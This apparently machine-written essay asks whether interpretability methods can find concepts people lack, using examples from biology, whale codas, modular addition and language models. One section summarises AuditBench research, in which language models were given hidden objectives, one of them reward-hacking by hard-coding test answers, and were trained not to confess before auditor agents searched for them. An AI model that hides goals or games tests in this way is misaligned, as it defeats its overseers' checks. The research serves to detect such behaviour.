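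Length is an old concept, and cancer researchers already study fragment lengths as a way to detect tumours early. The new finding was the link to Alzheimer's, which nobody had explored systematically. The team could recognise this link because they knew how to measure length and had already trained a probe for it.

To test the link, the researchers built a simple statistical model that does not use Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, then tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing would score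 0.5.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is reasonable evidence that fragment length carries some information about Alzheimer's, since the interval for length excludes 0.5. It is much weaker evidence that length works better than methylation, because the two intervals overlap a lot. The team acknowledges that length might reflect an artefact of sample collection rather than the disease. Testing on a separate study makes this less likely, but 25 people is a very small sample.

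The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that failed on another laboratory's samples would get the same score.

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). "Major" seems premature until results are in from the larger studies now under way. But the finding did surprise the team, which expected one signal, found another, and then tested it without the model.

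Pleiades arranges DNA fragment lengths along a U-shaped curve, and several lengths stand out on it. Some have a known explanation. For example, 167 base pairs is the usual length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell, plus a short linker. The others could be noise, or lengths whose importance biologists haven't noticed.

### Sperm whale calls

Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, and nobody knows what individual codas mean. Biologists have mostly classified codas by the number and timing of their clicks.

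Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a network to generate artificial codas from random numbers and a code of five binary digits. They trained a second network to distinguish its output from 2,209 recordings of real codas, and a third to recover the code from the generated sound. The generator was rewarded for producing realistic codas from which the code could be recovered, which favored using each digit to control some important property of a coda.

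To find out what a digit did, the researchers set it to values far beyond the 0 and 1 used in training and measured how the sound changed. One digit mainly controlled the number of clicks and how regular their timing was. Biologists already considered these properties important, so this was a useful check. Another digit controlled the average frequency of the clicks, and a third controlled how much that frequency varied within a coda. Researchers had not previously treated either as potentially meaningful.

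Beguš and colleagues call the whale data alien "in the true sense of the word", meaning only that people know little about it. Average frequency is an ordinary concept from acoustics. They acknowledge that a person has to specify each property before the method can test for it. They identified no property for the other two digits, which might control something nobody thought to measure, or nothing important.

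Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues followed up this clue in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* by analysing 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags. When they removed the silences between clicks, they could see and hear two kinds of coda. In one kind, the clicks have a single strong frequency below 10 kHz, and in the other they have two. In about 78% of codas, every click was of the same kind. The researchers named the two kinds "a" and "i", by analogy with human vowels.

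Of these cases, this one comes closest to a new concept, because it is a new way of grouping codas. It is still a mild example, since a short phrase can identify each group, and so it was an unlabelled concept until the researchers named it. The grouping also came from people studying real recordings, and the network's only contribution was to draw their attention to frequency.

Whether the whales use the distinction is much less certain. Marine biologist Luke Rendell told Science News (*AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*) that the pattern could be an artefact of recording, and that there is no evidence that whales respond to it. Stephanie King, also a marine biologist, thinks the pattern may just reflect how alert a whale is. Beguš replied that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, although they had not yet published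 that work.

*How articulate are the whales* re-analysed the public data. Its author expected the two kinds to disappear under different settings, but in more than half of the settings tried, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. The author now accepts that the pattern is real but argues that the whales don't control it. On this view, each click reaches the water both directly and by reflection inside the whale's head, and the second frequency appears when the two interfere. Commenters answered that whales might control the reflection. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* cites a suggestion that muscles could change the distance between the reflecting air sacs by 10%.

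Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, that the two kinds are related to the traditional coda types. That makes them look more like part of an organised system, but it doesn't show that whales hear the difference or care about it. The most direct test would be to see whether whales respond differently to the two kinds.

### Recognising a find and testing it

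Whenever these teams could identify what a model had represented, they already had something to compare it with, such as a simulated angle, a database entry or a fragment length. Outside measurements, by contrast, showed whether the finding was true of the world.

Suppose the nine features behind the Alzheimer's classifier had not correlated with anything anyone knew how to measure. The team could still have run Pleiades on blood from 25 new people and checked whether the features predicted a diagnosis. If they did, that would have been a strong reason to take them seriously. But the team could not have built a simple test that didn't need Pleiades, or told other laboratories what to look for. An outside measurement, such as a diagnosis, can therefore help researchers decide whether a feature matters even when it matches no existing concept, but they still need such a concept to work out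 what the feature is.

People might close that gap by learning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Biologists could compare proteins that activate an unexplained feature with similar proteins that don't, then try to sort new proteins into the two groups. The whale researchers did something similar when they followed a rough clue back to the recordings and found a distinction they could hear.

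As with language models, the lack of a clear new concept so far is only weak evidence that there are none. A feature for an unfamiliar concept would match no known label, so it would be grouped with the noise among the many unmatched features. The most promising unmatched features are probably those that predict a laboratory measurement, such as a protein's melting temperature, better than any labelled feature does.

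## Whether a planted testbed can hold structure its designers did not anticipate

Nobody knows how many of the unmatched features in a protein model are unfamiliar concepts, because nobody has a list of what the model contains. A planted testbed comes with such a list, its answer key, but a designer has to be able to describe the planted structure to write that key. It seems that a testbed can therefore only test for things its designer anticipated, so a method could do well on every testbed without ever finding a concept that people lack.

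This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it leaves open who anticipated the structure and in what respect. A designer may know exactly what is in a model while the people searching it don't. A designer may also know what kind of structure a model contains without knowing anything about the specific structure there.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, as in the auditing game from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the investigators don't see the answer key. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was graded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the objective.

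A person can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know what was planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

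When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but on one model that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, features related to AI governance raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for programming contests, but the agent still failed to work out the behaviour.

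The designers of these tests could describe each planted behaviour in a sentence, and only the auditor did not know what it was. The audits therefore test whether an investigator can find a familiar concept without knowing which one to look for. This is harder than confirming a stated hypothesis, but easier than finding a concept the investigator lacks altogether.

The models also contain things that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and they acknowledge that an agent may report one of these, "complicating the win criteria". Such a report could be true, new and important, and the judge would still mark it wrong because it isn't in the answer key. So a testbed can easily contain structure its designers did not anticipate, but it has no way to give credit for finding it.

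The key can also be wrong about what the designers did plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven of the 13 passed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that designers should also check that a model keeps its general abilities, and shows that few earlier projects reported doing so.

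Auditors can also report hidden behaviours that nobody planted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read a model's answers without a list of possible behaviours. When the audited model's instructions forbade it to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it was clean, even if nothing had been planted. An audit therefore needs to include some unmodified models. Otherwise, an auditor that always reports something will look better than it is.

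### Concepts withheld from training

Designers can also hide concepts from the model's training labels. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained image models with broad labels such as "contains vegetables". They then used sparse autoencoders to split each broad concept into narrower ones, hoping to find ones such as "contains onions". They had labels for many narrower concepts but kept them in a separate "concept bank" and did not train the first model on them.

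They matched each concept in the bank to the discovered concept that fit it best, and accepted the match if it scored above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. On five datasets, the final models averaged 0.85 to 0.93 when predicting the matched concepts. Control models of the same design, trained without labels for the narrower concepts, scored 0.73 to 0.88. The first model had evidently learned something about onions without having labels for them.

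However, Hill and colleagues excluded every discovered concept that matched nothing in the bank from both the evaluation and the final model. This was sensible because they wanted to save people the work of labelling, but if the model had a concept that people lack, they would have excluded it too.

They had no bank for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they relied on 20 human judges instead. A program chose a name for each discovered concept from a dictionary, and the judges decided whether pictures assigned to the concept fitted the name. The judges said yes in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. A concept that nobody listed in advance can pass this test, provided the dictionary has a word for it.

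In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect a missing concept before anyone knows what it is. They imagine a person who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to rise whenever the other falls. But on a round Earth, someone who goes deeper underground gets closer to both poles. Depth, which is missing from the person's ontology, makes two familiar concepts behave in a way that the ontology rules out.

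Their test checks for a similar contradiction between a model's features and a set of known concepts. In the example, the two distances normally move in opposite directions, so their relationship has a negative sign. Each distance is also negatively related to depth. Multiplying those two negative signs gives a positive, which conflicts with the negative sign between the distances. Parisini and colleagues call such a conflict frustration.

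The test was scored on 600 artificial datasets containing both known and unknown concepts. One setting controlled whether the unknown concepts reinforced, contradicted or had nothing to do with the relationships among the known ones. The frustration score was higher when the unknown concepts contradicted those relationships, but only in a version that gave more weight to whatever affected the model's predictions.

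The unknown concepts in this artificial data are columns of random numbers, so they have no meaning that a designer could have had in mind. The designers fixed only how the columns vary with the known concepts. This improves on hiding the word "onion", but the score indicates only that something is missing. It also depends on a contradiction, so it could easily miss a new concept unrelated to the known ones.

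In the tests on real data, the researchers chose the "unknown" concept themselves. For example, they trained one model to detect sarcastic headlines using positive and negative sentiment, and another that also used the intensity of the sentiment. Frustration was higher in the model without intensity, and a similar test on pictures of gulls and terns had the same result. Both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and came from ten training runs on overlapping data, so they are fairly weak evidence.

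### Networks compiled from programs

Answer keys are most complete for networks that are compiled from a program instead of trained. A compiler such as Google DeepMind's Tracr translates a short program directly into a network's weights. The program might, for example, replace each letter of a word with the number of times that letter appears. The designer then knows what every part of the network does, and can score an analyst who has not seen the program on each of its steps.

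This leaves almost no room for an unanticipated mechanism, but the mechanism may still have unanticipated consequences. A program that lists the prime numbers can be written in a few lines, yet mathematicians have spent centuries finding patterns in its output. If an analyst found one of those patterns by studying a network compiled from that program, the network's designer might not have known about it. The key would describe how the network finds primes but would not include the pattern.

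### A rule that nobody has read

A designer can avoid knowing the key's contents by letting a computer write it. Suppose every input to a network is a string of 20 bits. A program picks 6 of the 20 positions at random, which it can do in 38,760 ways. For each of the 64 patterns those six bits can form, the program tosses a coin to decide whether the answer is yes or no. Each choice of positions therefore allows 2^64 rules, or about 18 billion billion. The program labels some examples with its rule, and a network learns from them. Nobody opens the file containing the rule.

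A yes-or-no rule that depends on six positions, with its answers set by coin tosses, might give "yes" for 35 of the 64 patterns. It has no name and almost certainly no description much shorter than the full list of answers. The designer has never seen those answers, but did anticipate the form of the rule.

Scoring doesn't require anyone to read the rule. An analyst studies the network and reports which positions matter and the answer for each pattern. The program then draws new inputs and counts how often the report's answer matches the rule's.

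An analyst who finds only some of the positions still gets partial credit. If the analyst finds five of the six, each pattern in the report covers two patterns of the real rule. Half the time those two have the same answer, and the report can always be right. Otherwise, it can be right only half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The table below assumes that the analyst gives the best available answer for each pattern.

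| Positions found | Expected accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 64% |
| None | 55% |

So a key can exist even if the designer can't describe the particular structure, contrary to what the dilemma assumes. The designer only has to describe the structure's form, which can be very broad. For example, the computer could draw from all programs up to 1,000 characters long. The designer would then have anticipated the results only in the sense of having set the length limit.

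This testbed has a practical weakness, which is that an analyst who knows the form could solve the puzzle without looking at the network. The analyst could check, for each of the 38,760 sets of positions, whether inputs that agree on those positions always have the same label. To test interpretability, the designer would have to hide the form from the analyst as well, or withhold the labelled examples and ask how the network computes the answer.

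### Modular addition

Another way to avoid planting an answer is to specify a task and let the network find its own solution. The best-known case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count starts again at 0 after 112.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got nearly all the other sums right, so it must have found a general method, which the researchers had not specified.

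The researchers noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They eventually worked out that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. At a frequency k, going up by one means turning through k/113 of a full circle. If w stands for that angle, the network can find where a + b belongs from the positions of a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

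cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. The main network in the study used five frequencies and added their scores. The table compares the right answer to 100 + 20 with one wrong answer, giving all five frequencies equal weight for simplicity.

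| Frequency | Score for 7 (right) | Score for 15 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

With frequency 14 alone, 7 and 15 are nearly tied. With all five, 7 wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues had no answer key, so they checked their account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output sharply increased its errors, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss (a measure of error) by 70%. They also found ten directions in the activity of the network's neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

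This is the clearest counterexample to the dilemma. The researchers found a structure that nobody had planted, described it and showed that their description was right. But people already had the concepts involved. Rotations and trigonometric identities are centuries old, and the short phrase "adding by turning round a circle" conveys the idea. The surprise was that a network would use them for this task.

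Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also mentions methods that don't use trigonometric identities, in models without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between input positions. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in models that do the sums with images. A designer who wrote the trigonometric method into the answer key in advance would have marked some correct analyses wrong.

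Multiplication on the same kind of clock took longer to understand. When researchers broke the network's activity into frequencies, as they had for addition, they found a dense mixture of all of them. This suggested that the network used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

A clock with seven hours shows how the right order helps. The successive powers of 3 on this clock are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list, 2 is second and 6 is third, and their places add up to 5. The fifth number is 5, which is the product of 2 and 6 on this clock, because 12 − 7 = 5. Listing the numbers in this order therefore turns multiplication into addition. When the analysts arranged the numbers this way, only a few frequencies remained, and the method was clear. The wrong categories had hidden a simple structure, as they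 had with Othello-GPT.

A network may also do its task without finding anything so tidy. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (roughly, "Can AI achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough?"), describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would find the law of gravity, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Nobody had anticipated those laws either, but they are of no use to physicists.

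### Models from before a concept existed

A model trained only on old text should lack concepts that came later, and we know from history what those concepts are. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model limited to nineteenth-century text described an enlarged lung when given the word "computer". In texts of that period, "computation" appeared mostly in life-insurance tables and medical statistics, so the model linked computing to mortality and then to disease.

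In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that they trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing published in 1936. They have not yet reported a score on this test. Zhang describes how Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists at the time. One of its outputs suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, though, imitating the language of old physics without seeming to understand it.

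*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a stricter test that credits a model only for exactly reproducing a result that postdates its training data. This makes scoring easy, but it only works for discoveries that have one exact form, so a model that described quanta in its own words would get no credit.

Leaks of later text into the training data are a serious problem for all these tests. Old books often have modern introductions, and archives misdate some documents. Levine and colleagues found that their model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) includes a test that measures how much a model has learned about events after its cutoff. Without such a check, an apparent discovery may have come from the model's training data.

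In these tests, the writers of the training text did not anticipate the concept, but the scorers know it well. This is closer to real discovery than a blind audit, because a whole culture lacked the concept. However, the answer key contains only concepts that people later invented and taught to each other, so it can't include an alien one.

Researchers could also reverse the test by using the old model in place of the people. A modern model has many concepts that a 1930 model lacks, such as "computer program". An analyst could extract examples of one of these concepts from the modern model, show them to the old model, and see whether it learned to recognise new cases. The researchers would know the right answers, even though the old model started without the concept.

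In a somewhat similar experiment, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text some short Python programs and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, and all the solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, one model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is modest evidence that a learner can pick up part of a later concept from examples, although the examples came from human programmers and the learner was not a person.

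### Writing the key afterwards

The modular addition example suggests a general way out of the dilemma. The answer key can come after the finding, as long as researchers can check the finding without already knowing the answer. They can do this in at least three ways. They can intervene on the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the finding implies. They can use the finding to predict new data, as with the random rule. Or they can teach the concept and see whether the pupil does better on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's concepts.

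A badly chosen test can pass a description that contains no information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Scientists often try to reduce a complicated system to a few variables, and one standard test is whether those variables predict their own future. The study applied this test to a reduction that replaces every state of the system with zero. The reduction passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because a value that is always zero is very easy to predict.

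A second test checked whether the reduction preserved measurements that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and it rejected the empty description on all 129. The researchers then built systems whose right reduction they knew, and the two tests together accepted all 24 right answers and none of the 72 bad ones. Unlike the first test, the second depends on something outside the description. A prediction is therefore good evidence for a finding only if the analyst didn't choose what to predict.

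A test that rejects fake features can still accept labels for real ones too easily. In another experiment from *Null Controls*, researchers labelled features in small language models by the word that tended to come next when the feature was active. This test rejected all 16 fake features. But when the researchers removed real features that had passed, the model got specifically worse at predicting the labelled word in only 45% of cases. For comparison features with similar activity, the figure was 0.5%. The labels were therefore highly informative, but the intervention failed to support more than half of them. Some may have failed because the intervention test wasn't sensitive enough.

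This kind of test is harder to run on a feature with no name, because the researchers need an independent way to decide which cases belong to the concept. They could try teaching the concept to a person, who would study half of the examples and then sort new ones without seeing the feature's activity. If removing the feature harmed the model mainly on the cases the person had picked out, that would be good evidence that the person and the model were using the same concept. An untrained copy of the network would again be a useful control.

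### What the analyst missed

These checks can show that a finding is real and useful, but not that the search was complete. If an analyst reports ten concepts and all ten pass, the model might contain only those ten or ten thousand. Nobody can tell what fraction the analyst found, because there is no answer key that gives the total, as there is when an auditor finds 7 of 14 planted behaviours.

Two teams could roughly estimate the total number of concepts by searching separately and comparing their lists. If one finds 40 concepts, the other finds 30 and they have 12 in common, then the second team found 30% of the first team's concepts. If its 30 concepts are also 30% of the total, there are about 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But the method assumes that all the concepts are equally easy to find. If both teams label features with a language model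 and discard those that get no good label, they will tend to miss the same concepts, mostly unnamed ones, and their estimate will be too low.

Intervention can do better in simple cases. Nanda and colleagues showed that their network still worked after they removed everything from its output except what they had explained, so they can't have missed anything important to that task. In principle, researchers could do the same with a large model by keeping only the concepts they understand and measuring how much performance drops. The drop would roughly indicate how much they had missed, though many small errors in familiar concepts could also contribute to it.

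### What success says about concepts people lack

Success on a testbed is good evidence that a method can find structure of the same form planted in the same way, but much weaker evidence about anything else. In AuditBench, the agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both contained the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the designers had planted and concealed them. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a behaviour into a model this way changes a small and fairly readable part of it. A concept that a model learned gradually from millions of proteins might be much more spread out.

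A method's failure on a testbed is hard to interpret too. A method that can't find a random six-bit rule may still find new concepts in biology, because a useful concept usually has some internal order and a random rule has none. Testbeds with random content would be more informative if the computer drew rules with some order, such as short programs, and recorded the length of the description each one needed. Researchers could then see whether a method's success fell as descriptions got longer. If it did, they would have reason to suspect that the method was missing concepts in real models, although they couldn't learn from any testbed score how many such concepts real models have.

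A testbed could even contain an alien concept in the strict sense. Suppose the random rule depended on 20 positions out of 40 instead of 6 out of 20. The list of answers would have 1,048,576 entries with no pattern, and no person could learn to apply it. A large enough network could memorise it, and a computer could score any report about it. An analyst with good tools might identify all 20 positions, copy out the whole list and get a perfect score, but still be unable to use the concept without looking up every answer.
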